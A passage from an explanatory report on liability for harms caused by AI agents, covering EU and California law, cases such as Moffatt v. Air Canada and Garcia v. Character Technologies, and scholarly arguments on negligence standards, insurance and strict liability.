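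The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to personal property or data. It does not cover a business's purely financial losses, so the company whose agent paid the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contracts or other law. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped other victims, but the European Commission withdrew it, and in 2025 the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

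Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. The law does not specify any controls, but a company can no longer use its agent's autonomy to avoid questions about how it supervised the agent.

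Air Canada had tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its website's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision is weak authority for AI agents because it came from a small-claims tribunal and the chatbot only gave information.

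In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treating the app as a product for some of the claims. The parties later agreed to settle. The court did not consider whether the company should have used a spending limit, an approval step or a stop command.

### Voluntary standards as evidence of negligence

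Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have some influence in American negligence cases. They also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. If the same holds for AI, a company that follows a recognised standard and records its decisions would be easier to defend.

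The argument is strongest for cheap controls that similar companies already use. Banks often let business customers limit daily transfers. After a large loss, a company that had given its agent unlimited access would have to explain why it hadn't used that option, much like the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*. A court would find it harder to judge a monitor, because there is little agreement on how well one should work.

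American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so many disputes over agents will depend on contracts. A developer can use a contract to limit its liability to a business customer, which then bears more of the risk and has more reason to add its own controls.

Negligence law also affects what insurers ask for. Courts often compare a company with others in its industry, so Trout expects insurers to help clients reach the usual standard but not necessarily to raise it. A higher standard could increase an insurer's costs, because clients that fell short would lose more cases.

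Trout therefore prefers strict liability for AI catastrophes, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Trout cites as a precedent the American laws of the 1910s that made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery probably accounts for some of that fall, so the figure does not show how much the insurers achieved.

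Many legal scholars also support strict liability because it may be impossible to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the usual argument is biased because it overlooks some consequences of expanding liability. For example, insurers might exclude more AI risks. The firm with $50 million in assets would then be strictly liable for $1 billion in harm but still have only $50 million to lose.
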